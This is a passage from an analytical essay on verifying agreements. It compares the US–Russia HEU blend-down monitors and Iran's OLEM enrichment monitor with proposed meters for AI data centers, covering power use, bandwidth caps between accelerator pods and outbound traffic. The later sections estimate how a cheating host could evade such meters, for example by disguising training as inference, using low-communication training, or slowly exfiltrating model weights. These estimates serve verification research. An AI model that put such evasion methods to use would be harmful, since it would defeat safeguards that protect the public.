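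The BDMS then covered all the blending, but Russia had already done much of it. Russia had delivered LEU from 51 tonnes of HEU by the end of 1998, before any BDMS was running. At the planned 30 tonnes a year, which Timbie says Russia met from 1999, the total would have reached about 225 tonnes by October 2004. So roughly 10 percent of the 500 tonnes was blended with no continuous monitoring, and another 35 percent was blended when only some of the plants had it.

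The agreement ended in 2013 because the two countries had completed it. *Looking Back* (2013), by the former Russian officials Pavlov and Rybachenkov, reports that Russia did not intend to extend it because the state nuclear company Rosatom wanted the remaining surplus HEU for Russia's own nuclear industry. Russia also had less commercial reason to continue, since a 2008 change to an American trade agreement let it sell directly to power companies and supply up to 20 percent of the US market from 2014 to 2020.

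### Why Russia agreed

Money has the most direct support of the possible reasons. Pavlov and Rybachenkov write that the original idea appealed to Moscow because it promised billions of dollars in hard currency when the nuclear industry was short of state funding. Pavlov had been a senior official in the atomic energy ministry, and Rybachenkov worked on disarmament in the foreign ministry. They say the deal brought in almost 3 percent of the Russian federal government's revenue in 1999.

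American trade law made proof that the uranium came from HEU especially valuable to Russia. In 1992 the Commerce Department ordered importers to post a deposit or bond of 116 percent of the value of uranium from Russia, which stopped the trade. A later settlement allowed unlimited imports of enrichment work from weapons HEU but still kept out most newly enriched Russian uranium. Russia could sell its enrichment work to the United States on a large scale only if the American government believed that it came from old warheads. The atomic energy ministry, which had to accept the monitors at the blending plants it ran, also controlled the company whose LEU sales depended on them.

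The $100 million explains less of Russia's acceptance than its timing suggests. The money paid for a whole package, so nobody can say how much of it was for the BDMS. Russia also took more than two years after receiving it to let the equipment in.

Payment disputes do not seem to have stopped the work either. Russia suspended LEU deliveries from August 1998 through March 1999, partly because of a dispute over the price of the natural uranium component. But the Russian regulator approved the BDMS in November 1998, and the joint committee accepted it in February 1999, both during the suspension. If the ministry had been using the equipment to bargain over that price, this would have been an obvious time to hold it back.

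A comparison within the 1996 package gives the best evidence that narrow scope mattered. Russia agreed to several measures together, for the same advance payment, so the payment cannot explain differences in how it carried them out. Monitors were using portable uranium detectors by 1997, but the BDMS took until 1999. The slowest measure would have exposed the most sensitive secret, the classified shapes of weapon parts. In mid-1999 the Americans were still negotiating to watch workers cut up those parts.

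This comparison has limits. The portable detectors revealed about as little as the BDMS enrichment monitor but arrived about two years earlier, so something other than secrecy must have delayed the BDMS. Most likely, it needed far more safety review because it contained neutron sources and was permanently fixed to the pipes of a working plant. The package also included only a few measures, and the Energy Department was trying to solve the problem of the shapes by covering the parts.

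Pavlov and Rybachenkov stress that the monitoring was narrow, describing it as measurements of gas flow and enrichment in three pipes. They say that Russia would not have allowed blending in the United States because the isotopic composition of its HEU was classified. In 2005 the Americans still planned 24 visits to the four plants and kept the Novouralsk office staffed. Pavlov and Rybachenkov are therefore wrong, at least for that year, to say that the equipment made regular visits unnecessary, which would have given Russia another reason to want it. The equipment was due to replace the blend-point samples at Novouralsk, but that was a much smaller relief than an end to regular visits would have been.

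Because Russia controlled certification, it could accept the equipment without taking the Americans' word that it was safe. It could set the requirements, search the crates and refuse final approval. This control may have helped the ministry agree, since the December 1996 terms already promised that the equipment would meet Russian rules. But the certification reviews also caused much of the delay. A host could use such reviews to block a meter without openly refusing it, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from ordinary caution.

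Americans who worked on the program emphasize personal contact. Benton and colleagues credit it with "mutual respect for national security interests" and professional relationships. Mastal and colleagues, who include three staff members from the Novouralsk plant, say that certification succeeded only because technical staff in both countries coordinated their work, with monthly conference calls that became more frequent as installation approached. The plant also already had some experience hosting American monitors, because the permanent office had opened in August 1996, two months before the ministry agreed to the stronger measures.

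These accounts come from participants describing their own success, but contact probably did speed up the paperwork. However, it could not overcome a reluctant ministry. Mayak was interested in demonstrating how to cover weapon parts during cutting, but by 1999 the ministry had not approved the demonstration. Zelenogorsk waited four years longer than Novouralsk for its equipment, although Americans had been visiting both plants regularly.

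Of the possible reasons Russia accepted the equipment, reciprocity has the weakest support. The paired annexes show that it was part of the bargain, and it may have made American monitors easier to defend in Russia. But Russia made little use of its rights. At a 1999 hearing held by a committee of the Russian parliament on leaving the agreement, critics attacked the price and the loss of strategic uranium. Rybachenkov, who defended the agreement there, recalls answering that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of HEU, that the industry needed the money, and that the price reflected the market when the deal was signed. He does not mention Russia's right to inspect American plants.

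There is good evidence that Russia wanted the sales and that it allowed measurements more readily than it let anyone see its weapon parts. It is much harder to say whether narrow scope would have been enough without the money, or whether the money would have been enough without Russian control over certification, because all of these conditions were present at all three blending plants and Russia never faced a similar meter with one of them missing.

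## How Iran accepted continuous monitoring and then ended it

Iran accepted the enrichment monitor, OLEM, as part of a larger deal, the JCPOA, much as Russia had accepted the BDMS as part of a deal with the United States. The Russian deal was completed in 2013, but the JCPOA began to collapse in 2018, when the United States left it while OLEM was still measuring gas at Natanz.

### One paragraph in a long agreement

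*Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, the first annex of the JCPOA, published by the European Union's diplomatic service, covers the monitor in one paragraph. Iran agreed to permit "the use of on-line enrichment measurement and electronic seals" for 15 years or longer, along with other modern technologies approved by the IAEA. The seals would report their status to inspectors. Iran also agreed to help the IAEA automatically collect recordings from the agency's instruments and send them to its working space at each nuclear site.

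The JCPOA paragraph does not specify pipes, quantities or levels of accuracy. The United States and Russia had settled their monitoring rights in 16 technical annexes, but the JCPOA's negotiators referred only to accepted IAEA practice. They also guaranteed delivery of the recordings only to a room on the site, not to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. This probably made it easier for Iran to withhold them later.

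OLEM supplemented inspections. Under the same annex, inspectors could enter any part of the Natanz enrichment plants daily, and Iran would accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors. The IAEA would monitor stored centrifuges, count the rotor tubes inside new ones for 20 years, and track uranium ore concentrate for 25. Iran also accepted a procedure for measuring the performance of three centrifuge models, information that hosts usually guard. The annex calls for the IAEA to protect industrial secrets, but Iran conceded so much else that it cannot have accepted OLEM mainly because it measured so little.

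Under the JCPOA, Iran got relief from sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear program (Irish Times, *'Very concrete, very tangible' steps made towards nuclear deal with Iran*, 2023). The annex added smaller benefits. Iran could sell enriched uranium beyond its 300-kilogram limit abroad in exchange for natural uranium. If it could not buy fuel for its research reactor in Tehran, the other powers would supply uranium enriched to 19.75 percent in batches of about 5 kilograms. Unlike Russia, Iran received nothing specifically for accepting monitoring equipment, so OLEM depended on the whole deal.

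### OLEM at Natanz

The IAEA (2016) announced the monitor on January 16, 2016, the day the JCPOA's nuclear limits took effect. Inspectors had already installed it at the Fuel Enrichment Plant, the larger of the two enrichment plants at Natanz. Massimo Aparo, who led the agency's Iran task force, said the IAEA had already been planning such a tool and sped up its development for the JCPOA. NNSA's *OLEM* (2016), a post by the US agency whose laboratories designed the monitor, traces it back to the US–Russia blending agreement, although that agreement's monitor, the BDMS, determined gas density differently.

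Before OLEM, inspectors took uranium samples and sent them to laboratories in Austria. Results took three weeks or longer, mostly because of shipping. The IAEA's target is to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, so the wait could use up most of that month. With OLEM, the agency expected to need fewer samples, but it kept some sampling because laboratory measurements are more precise.

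The IAEA's later reports contain little about what OLEM measured. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2023) states that from January 2016 until February 23, 2021, the agency checked Iran's commitments as the JCPOA prescribed, but it gives no OLEM readings.

Well before that period ended, Iran had exceeded the enrichment limit that OLEM was there to check. In May 2019, a year after the American exit, Iran began dropping its commitments step by step. From July 8, 2019, it enriched uranium to as much as 5 percent, above the 3.67 percent ceiling. Iran did this openly, so OLEM wasn't needed to detect the breach. OLEM supplied data for another 19 months, which could confirm how far Iran had gone, but it had no means of stopping the enrichment.

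Iran took the larger steps in enrichment at two plants that had no enrichment monitor until 2023. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 at Fordow, an underground plant at another site, and to 60 percent that April at the smaller pilot plant at Natanz.

### Recordings the IAEA could not read

On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped carrying out its JCPOA commitments altogether, but it left the IAEA's equipment running under a temporary understanding with the agency. Under the terms described in the June 2022 update of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the JCPOA cameras, OLEM and a flow meter at a heavy water plant would keep recording. Inspectors could service them every three months, but the data would stay under seal in Iran. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, Iran said it would hand over the data if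 the parties restored the JCPOA.

This kept open the IAEA's chance of an unbroken record and gave Iran something to trade. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022) describes the withheld footage as a pressure tactic to bring the deal back. Seals can reveal tampering with a recording but can't keep it from being destroyed, and part of the record was soon lost. In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some of the IAEA's equipment and destroyed data, and inspectors could not install replacement cameras until December.

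The arrangement ended in June 2022:

| Date | The enrichment monitor at Natanz |
|---|---|
| January 16, 2016 | The JCPOA takes effect with OLEM in place |
| February 23, 2021 | The IAEA loses access to the data, but OLEM keeps recording |
| June 8, 2022 | Iran announces a shutdown and tells the IAEA that OLEM will go |
| June 10, 2022 | The IAEA removes OLEM and stores it on site under seal |

It is unclear whether OLEM stopped recording on June 8 or June 10. Press TV's *Iran to turn off IAEA surveillance cameras operating outside safeguards agreement* (2022) quotes Iran's atomic energy organization as ordering a halt on June 8 to "the cameras of the On-Line Enrichment Monitor" and to the flow meter. OLEM has no camera, so the statement may have referred to cameras pointed at it. The Arms Control Association reads it that way, but the Los Angeles Times reports that Iran said it had shut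 off the devices themselves. The IAEA says OLEM operated until it was removed on June 10. By June 11, inspectors had also removed the 27 JCPOA cameras and the flow meter.

### Why Iran withdrew its consent

Iran's atomic energy organization said it had cooperated out of goodwill and the IAEA had come to treat this as a duty. In its letter to the IAEA, it said the equipment went beyond Iran's safeguards agreement, the inspection treaty the country has had with the IAEA since 1974. In September 2022 a spokesman repeated the argument in IRNA's *AEOI spox* (2022), a state news agency report, saying complaints about the missing monitoring had no legal basis because the monitoring had been part of the nuclear deal.

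Iran's argument had some merit for OLEM, because the IAEA itself listed the monitor among the equipment installed for the JCPOA, and the United States had been the first to leave that deal. But in 2021 Iran also stopped giving the IAEA early design information about new nuclear plants. The argument does not cover that step, because the IAEA considers providing this information a binding duty under the safeguards agreement.

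The timing suggests a more immediate motive. The IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member states, was about to vote on a resolution criticizing Iran's answers about uranium found at three undeclared sites, and Iranian officials had threatened to respond. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran acted on the enrichment monitors before the vote and announced the removal of the 27 cameras after it. Kazem Gharibabadi, a former Iranian envoy to the IAEA, told Iranian television that the United States, other Western countries and Israel had pressed the agency to exaggerate the issue.

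Iran chose which equipment to remove by its legal basis. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said "forty-something" cameras would remain because the safeguards agreement covered them. Iran left these cameras in place and removed OLEM, even though a camera in a plant can record far more than an enrichment monitor can. Iran had said more than 80 percent of the IAEA's cameras would keep running, but if Grossi's numbers are right, the share was between 60 and 65 percent.

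### What the gap cost

Grossi called the removals a "serious challenge" to the agency's work, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. On June 9 the IAEA estimated it could still use the existing recordings if inspectors reinstalled the equipment within three to four weeks. A longer gap would require much stricter checks. The September edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) noted that more than 12 weeks had passed.

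In May 2023 the IAEA concluded that even if Iran returned fully to the JCPOA, the agency could not restore "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken account of what a country has made and where it is. It would have to establish a new baseline, and could not rule out that Iran had meanwhile produced much more than inspectors had seen earlier. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2022), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, wrote that if Iran handed over the recordings, inspectors would have about a year and a half of video to review.

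The IAEA's list of what it could no longer reconstruct covers centrifuges, their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, but not enriched uranium. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants under the safeguards agreement and could weigh and sample uranium after it left the centrifuges. They had no comparable way to account for a rotor that had left a workshop while no camera was running. Losing OLEM therefore did less lasting damage than losing the cameras.

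Removing OLEM still left the IAEA with less information. The agency could only estimate how much uranium was inside the equipment at any time. A sample from a full cylinder shows only the average enrichment of everything that went into it, so inspectors cannot later determine how the enrichment varied from hour to hour. Seven months after OLEM's removal, the IAEA needed this kind of information about a different plant.

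### The particles at Fordow

The JCPOA imposed a 15-year ban on enrichment at Fordow, so OLEM initially had nothing to measure there. Iran resumed enrichment at the plant in November 2019. Three years later, it linked two cascades of advanced centrifuges to produce uranium enriched to 60 percent.

According to the February 2023 edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, inspectors arrived unannounced on January 21, 2023, and found that Iran had connected the two cascades in a way it had not declared. Iran said it had made the change on January 16, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day. On January 22, during a monthly check, inspectors took environmental samples, which pick up microscopic traces of uranium, at the point where the plant draws samples of its product. A laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent.

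Iran replied on February 20 that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it started making 60 percent uranium in November or when it replaced a feed cylinder. This was plausible because in April 2021, soon after Iran began enriching to 60 percent at the pilot plant, environmental samples had shown enrichment of up to 63 percent. On February 26 inspectors sampled the cylinder that had collected all of Fordow's 60 percent product since November and found nothing above that level. Iran also supplied operating data. On March 30 the IAEA told Iran that this information was "not inconsistent" with its explanation and that it had no further questions for the time being. The IAEA had found no sign that Iran had collected uranium above 60 percent.

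Britain, France and Germany (the E3) accepted that finding but objected to the enrichment. In *Safeguards agreement with Iran*, they called any enrichment to such levels "wholly unacceptable", whatever its intention, and said it had no credible civilian justification.

The IAEA presented the episode as proof that it could promptly detect changes in Iran's plants. That claim is fair for the new connection between the cascades, which inspectors found within five days. The evidence about enrichment came more slowly and was less complete. Particles show that uranium reached a certain enrichment level, but not how much of it did or for how long.

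The average enrichment of the material in the cylinder could not settle this either. By mid-February 2023, Fordow had produced 19.2 kilograms of UF6 at up to 60 percent. If 100 grams of that had been at 83.7 percent and the rest at 60, the average would have risen only to 60.12 percent. At that spring's production rate, the plant took about nine hours to produce 100 grams. A monitor on the product pipe that took a reading every ten minutes, as OLEM did in its Oak Ridge tests, would have taken more than 50 readings in that time. Those readings would have shown whether enrichment fluctuated briefly or held steady at a higher level.

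### New monitors in 2023

On March 4, 2023, Grossi and the head of Iran's atomic energy organization agreed on a joint statement saying that Iran would allow more monitoring "on a voluntary basis" (quoted in E3, 2023). Grossi said this included reinstalling cameras and an enrichment monitor, and that Iran had also accepted 50 percent more inspections at Fordow.

By the end of May, the IAEA had installed enrichment monitors at Fordow and at the Natanz pilot plant, the first at either site. Iran International, a Persian-language news channel based abroad, reports that they covered the only lines enriching to 60 percent. The agency also put cameras back in centrifuge workshops in Isfahan. In a June statement published by the IAEA (2023), Grossi said the monitors would help the agency detect changes in enrichment faster, but called the progress "a fraction of what we envisaged". The agency's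 May report still described the original equipment at Natanz as out of operation.

Iran thus accepted enrichment monitors at its two most sensitive plants less than a year after having OLEM removed, and without a return to the JCPOA. Pressure over the particles was the most likely reason. A continuous record could also support Iran's explanation if enrichment jumped by accident again, although Iran did not give this as a reason. Hosts may find it easier to accept a meter if its readings can clear them of suspicion. Iran agreed to further monitoring at Fordow when it prepared to raise the plant's output of uranium enriched to 60 percent from 4.7 to more than 34 kilograms a month, according to Iran Daily's *IAEA says Iran okays enhanced oversight at Fordo nuclear site*.

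The new monitors could not show whether Iran was enriching uranium anywhere else. A secret plant would need centrifuges, and counting rotor tubes had been the main way to notice if any went missing. But the IAEA had been unable to check centrifuge production since early 2021. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) quotes an E3 statement from June 2024 that the agency "does not know how many centrifuges Iran has and where they are located".

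### War and the loss of access

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on June 13. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

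On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency replied that no circumstances allowed Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed a new set of inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared them terminated on November 20, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on its program. By then, the board considered the United Nations resolutions that predated the JCPOA to be back in force, though Iran rejects this. Those resolutions require Iran to stop enrichment, so OLEM's original task of checking a 3.67 percent ceiling no longer matched the rules the agency had to verify.

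Iran let inspectors into undamaged sites. By late February 2026 they had visited every one at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran refused access to the bombed sites, writing that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats.

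The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva with Grossi present. The IAEA again stopped its inspections. Since then, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel and does not enrich uranium. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes Bushehr as the only site inspected since June 2025, but inspectors also visited other undamaged sites before the second war.

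No inspector has entered an Iranian enrichment plant since the June 2025 attacks, which hit Fordow and both plants at Natanz. The IAEA therefore cannot check the monitors it installed in 2023 or the OLEM equipment it left in storage at Natanz. It relies on commercial satellite images, which in early 2026 showed vehicles moving regularly around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored HEU. The images cannot show what is happening to the uranium inside.

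The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium at 440.9 kilograms just before the first attacks. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as 10 bombs. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by December 2026 it had not checked Iran's for almost 18 months. Even working enrichment monitors would not help find this uranium, because it was in storage. The IAEA also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe it is in the same tunnel network.

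Iran and Western governments blame each other for the lost monitoring. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA board meeting on November 19, 2026. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect. Najafi's argument is strongest for June 2025, when bombing prevented an inspection that Iran had agreed to. It is weaker for the following months, when Iran admitted inspectors to some sites and kept them out of others. It does not apply to OLEM, which Iran had ordered removed three years before the first attack.

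Iran has also raised the question of who might use the information that inspectors collect. In a letter described in the IAEA's November 2026 report, Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program, and demanded that nobody disclose or exploit what the agency learns. Someone choosing targets would get little use from an enrichment percentage and much more from a plant's location and operating times, and inspectors cannot install or service a meter without learning at least the location.

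## What a narrow meter could measure in an AI data center

All the gas leaving a centrifuge cascade passes through a pipe, and the share of uranium-235 in that gas distinguishes reactor fuel from bomb material. A narrow meter in an AI data center would likewise need a point that all the relevant activity has to pass through, and a quantity to measure there that differs between permitted and forbidden work.

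AI data centers run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act single out large training runs, using 10^26 arithmetic operations as the threshold for a frontier model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). But training and inference consist of the same basic arithmetic (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024), so counting an accelerator's operations does not show which one it is doing.

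*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes six ways to check an AI agreement. Two resemble the nuclear meters because they use devices outside the chips. Analog sensors record quantities such as power use, and network taps intercept data passing between accelerators. A meter could also go on the cable that connects the site to the outside world.

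### Electric power

Every operation takes energy, so a host cannot compute without drawing power. A meter on the supply line measures the power, and adding it up over time gives the energy used. The inspecting party can then calculate the largest number of operations the site could have performed:

N = E × η

Here N is the number of operations, E is the energy in joules, and η is the number of operations per joule for the best chips on the site.

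An accelerator of the Nvidia H100's generation performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A training run of 10^26 operations, for example, would therefore take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 accelerators for 100 days. If each accelerator draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Newer chips need less energy for the same run. The table's second column uses round assumptions for the generation of Nvidia's GB200.

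| | H100 generation | GB200 generation |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per second | 4 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Power per accelerator, with cooling | 1.4 kW | 2 kW |
| Energy for 10^26 operations | 97 GWh | 56 GWh |
| Steady power to finish 10^26 operations in a year | 11 MW | 6.3 MW |
| Steady power to finish 10^25 operations in a year | 1.1 MW | 0.6 MW |

On these figures, a site that never draws more than 5 megawatts could not finish a run of 10^26 operations within a year. An inspecting party could use a power meter to rule out such a run at the site without learning what its chips were doing. The party would have to assume the best efficiency any host could reach and consider sites that work together. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run.

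Large sites are much harder, because a site drawing 1 gigawatt uses 97 GWh in about four days. Here the meter could only support what Baker, Kulp and colleagues call compute accounting. The host declares all its jobs, and the inspecting party checks a sample by re-running parts of those jobs on a small cluster that both sides trust. The power readings then show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the site did. This resembles the balance at the Russian blend points, where the uranium-235 going in had to match what came out.

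Small errors matter in this balance. A 1-gigawatt site uses 8,760 GWh a year, and 5 percent of that is 438 GWh, enough for four runs of 10^26 operations on the older chips or nearly eight on the newer ones. An error of 1 percent would still leave room for most of a run on the older chips. The electricity meter can be accurate to 1 percent. The weak point is η, because a host that understates its declared job's efficiency has spare capacity to use elsewhere. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to work out, from a description of a job and a cluster, the best achievable efficiency and how much power the job should draw.

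The pattern of power use over time might show more than the total. In training, thousands of accelerators tend to work and pause together, while in inference their activity follows customer demand. Scher and Thiergart doubt that monitoring this pattern would stop a determined state, which could make training look like inference by accepting a 20 percent slowdown. They suggest letting an inspector read the code once while measuring the power, then comparing later readings with that baseline. This would make imitation harder, but the host would have to let the inspector read its code again whenever it changed the model.

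Electricity meters are a mature technology, but the methods for using them as evidence against a state that wants to cheat are not yet mature. In July 2025, the RAND paper listed suitable sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures and the analysis of the readings among the things engineers still had to develop or identify. Inspectors would also have to look for generators and batteries, because these can power a site without using the metered supply line.

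### Traffic between groups of accelerators

Training and inference differ much more in the data they move. Developers usually spread a large training run over many groups of accelerators, each with a copy of the model. Each group processes different examples and calculates gradients, which indicate how each weight should change. The groups then average their gradients before the next step, so each sends and receives about as much data as the whole model contains. In inference, a group mostly receives and sends tokens, the words and word pieces that models read and write.

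Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into pods of 128 accelerators. Data would move within a pod at the usual speeds of 400 gigabits a second or more, but between pods at no more than 1 megabit a second. Special network equipment would enforce the limit, and inspectors would check it through visits and cameras, without needing access to code, weights or training data. A meter that only counted bytes could check the same limit, though it would detect a breach instead of preventing it.

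They base the limit on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion weights. At 2 bytes per weight, one set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes. A training step took about 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send about 131 gigabytes a second. For inference, they estimate that a pod reads at most 40,000 tokens a second, or 85 kilobytes a second at 17 bits per token. The training rate is about 1.5 million times the inference rate, whereas weapons uranium is only about 20 times as enriched as reactor fuel.

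The limit would burden honest hosts. Loading the Llama model into a pod at 1 megabit a second would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could also exchange gradients during these full-speed periods, but they would have to train separately for about 28,000 steps in between, far more than the 500 or so in the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite. The limit might also rule out inference with images or video, which involve more data than text.

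A cheating host could try to connect the pods another way. Scher and Thiergart note that about 500 megabits a second, the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for joint training, so they suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

A pod within the limit can still train a model on its own. By the figures in the table, 128 H100-generation accelerators would need 62 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 128 GB200-generation accelerators would need 25, which is a comfortable margin. At a threshold of 10^25 operations, however, the newer pod would need only two and a half years, so after a few more generations of chips, 128 accelerators would be too many.

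Reinforcement learning may be a more serious gap. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which are text. A host could spread this work over many pods without exceeding 1 megabit a second, and could use the full-speed windows to load the updated weights. To a byte counter, the traffic would look like ordinary inference. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limit might stop working if companies change how they develop AI, and that agreements may eventually have to cover inference and the later stages of training.

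The network taps in the RAND paper would go further and read the contents of the traffic. In principle, they could distinguish reinforcement learning from customer service. But a tap would handle the host's most valuable data, and it would be a narrow meter only if a sealed device did the analysis and released only the result. The analysis would have to prove that the cluster did only what the host declared, using everything the accelerators send each other, including the programs they run. Baker and colleagues describe this problem as unsolved. The strongest versions of the taps would also need redesigned hardware next to each chip.

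The limit on bytes is closer to being ready for use, since Scher and Thiergart think it needs only minor modifications to existing network equipment. They also describe a more flexible device, a secure processor that shares a tamper-proof box with the accelerator and controls which other chips the accelerator can exchange data with. In 2024, they expected engineers could design and test one version of this device in less than two years. But the RAND paper, published the following summer, warned that states could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip technical measures until research progressed substantially.

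### Training with less communication

The limit on communication between pods works only if training needs far more communication than inference. Researchers have been reducing how much training needs, because companies want to train one model in several places without paying for extremely fast links between them.

One approach is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the overall change. Scher and Thiergart report that with 500 steps between exchanges, a model of 150 million weights performed about as well as one trained the usual way. At 1.1 billion weights, training with 125 steps between exchanges did slightly worse than the usual method, and training with 500 did worse still. The other approach is to send less data each time. CocktailSGD compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the result, but only in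 fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a model that already works.

To set their limit, Scher and Thiergart assumed that each approach could save a cheating host a factor of 100 and that the savings would multiply. The third row of the table uses the harsher assumption that the best result for each approach would hold for a model of 405 billion weights.

| Activity of a 128-accelerator pod | Data rate needed | Compared with the 1-megabit limit |
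|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s | 1,000,000 times |
| 100 times fewer exchanges, each 100 times smaller | 13.1 MB/s | 105 times |
| 500 times fewer exchanges, each 117 times smaller | 2.2 MB/s | 18 times |
| Inference with text | 85 KB/s | 0.7 times |

Even in the third row, a host that kept to the limit would train roughly 18 times more slowly. But the gap between training and inference has shrunk from a factor of 1.5 million to about 26. The experiments behind these figures date from 2023 and 2024, so they indicate that a host could do at least this well by late 2026. A model with a tenth as many weights and the same time per step would also need only a tenth of the data rate, which would bring the third row to less than twice the limit.

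The inspecting party has some room to lower the limit in response. Scher and Thiergart think tokens could probably shrink from 17 bits to less than one, which would let the limit fall by a similar factor without slowing text inference. But both sides would have to keep renegotiating the limit, and the host would know more than the inspecting party about the latest training methods.

### Traffic leaving the site

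A meter on the site's outside connection could help check compliance with rules against moving a model's weights out of the building and against training a model jointly with other sites. The measurement is simple because network equipment routinely counts the bytes it sends.

A connection fast enough for a popular service is also fast enough to send out a copy of the model within half an hour. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 2 bytes each, or 2 terabytes, and the site has a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Sending out the whole model takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If each user receives 50 tokens a second at 17 bits per token, the same connection can carry text to almost 12 million users at once.

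A byte counter would detect a sudden transfer at full speed but miss a slow one. Text traffic for a million simultaneous users comes to 0.85 gigabits a second. A thief who hid the weights in an extra 1 percent of traffic could get them all out in 22 days, and the daily variation in customer demand would easily hide the increase. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that compressing the weights to about 1 bit each may be enough if the thief can retrain the model afterward. The hidden transfer would then take less than a day and a half.

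They also describe a proposal to limit uploads so strictly that stealing a model would take too long. A limit of about 1.9 megabits a second would stretch the 2 terabytes over 100 days and leave enough capacity for about 2,200 users at 17 bits per token. A research site with few outside users could work under such a limit, but a site that serves the public would have to compress its text far more than the thief compressed the weights.

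The outside connection is an even worse place to detect joint training. Two sites training the trillion-weight model would ordinarily need 27 minutes to exchange gradients after every step of a few seconds, which would make training impractical. But if they compressed the gradients 100-fold and exchanged them every 100 steps, each exchange would take only 16 seconds out of roughly ten minutes. The limit between pods is more robust mainly because it is 10,000 times lower than this connection's capacity.

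Theft and joint training also call for different limits. Scher and Thiergart explain that if one exchange of gradients takes ten hours, that may be enough to discourage joint training, which needs many exchanges. Ten hours would not protect against theft, which needs only one transfer. A thief might also avoid the cable by carrying the data out on a 2-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket.

### Operations and danger

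Each of these meters checks whether a host follows a rule about how it uses its computers, but it can't show whether the rule reduces danger. For uranium, the link between enrichment limits and danger is physical. Nobody, however skilled, can make a bomb from uranium enriched to 4 percent without enriching it further, so the 20 percent threshold means the same as it did decades ago.

The number of operations in a training run has no such fixed meaning. It is more like separative work, the measure of effort spent on enrichment, than enrichment itself. An engineer can use a fixed formula to calculate how much HEU a given amount of separative work will produce, but better training methods change what a given number of operations can achieve. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the size of a run was a proxy for danger but unlikely to remain a sufficient one.

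By December 2026, figures from Anthropic, a leading AI company and the maker of the Claude models, showed the largest weakness of that proxy. According to 机器之心's account of *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, held that progress in algorithms had become the main source of growth in what models can do. The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan expected that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single run.

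A meter that perfectly enforced a limit of 10^26 operations would therefore have allowed these models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for most treaty proposals that rely on monitoring computing power, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply pointed out that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. The post's objection still has force, because a limit meant to hold for years must also cover later methods.

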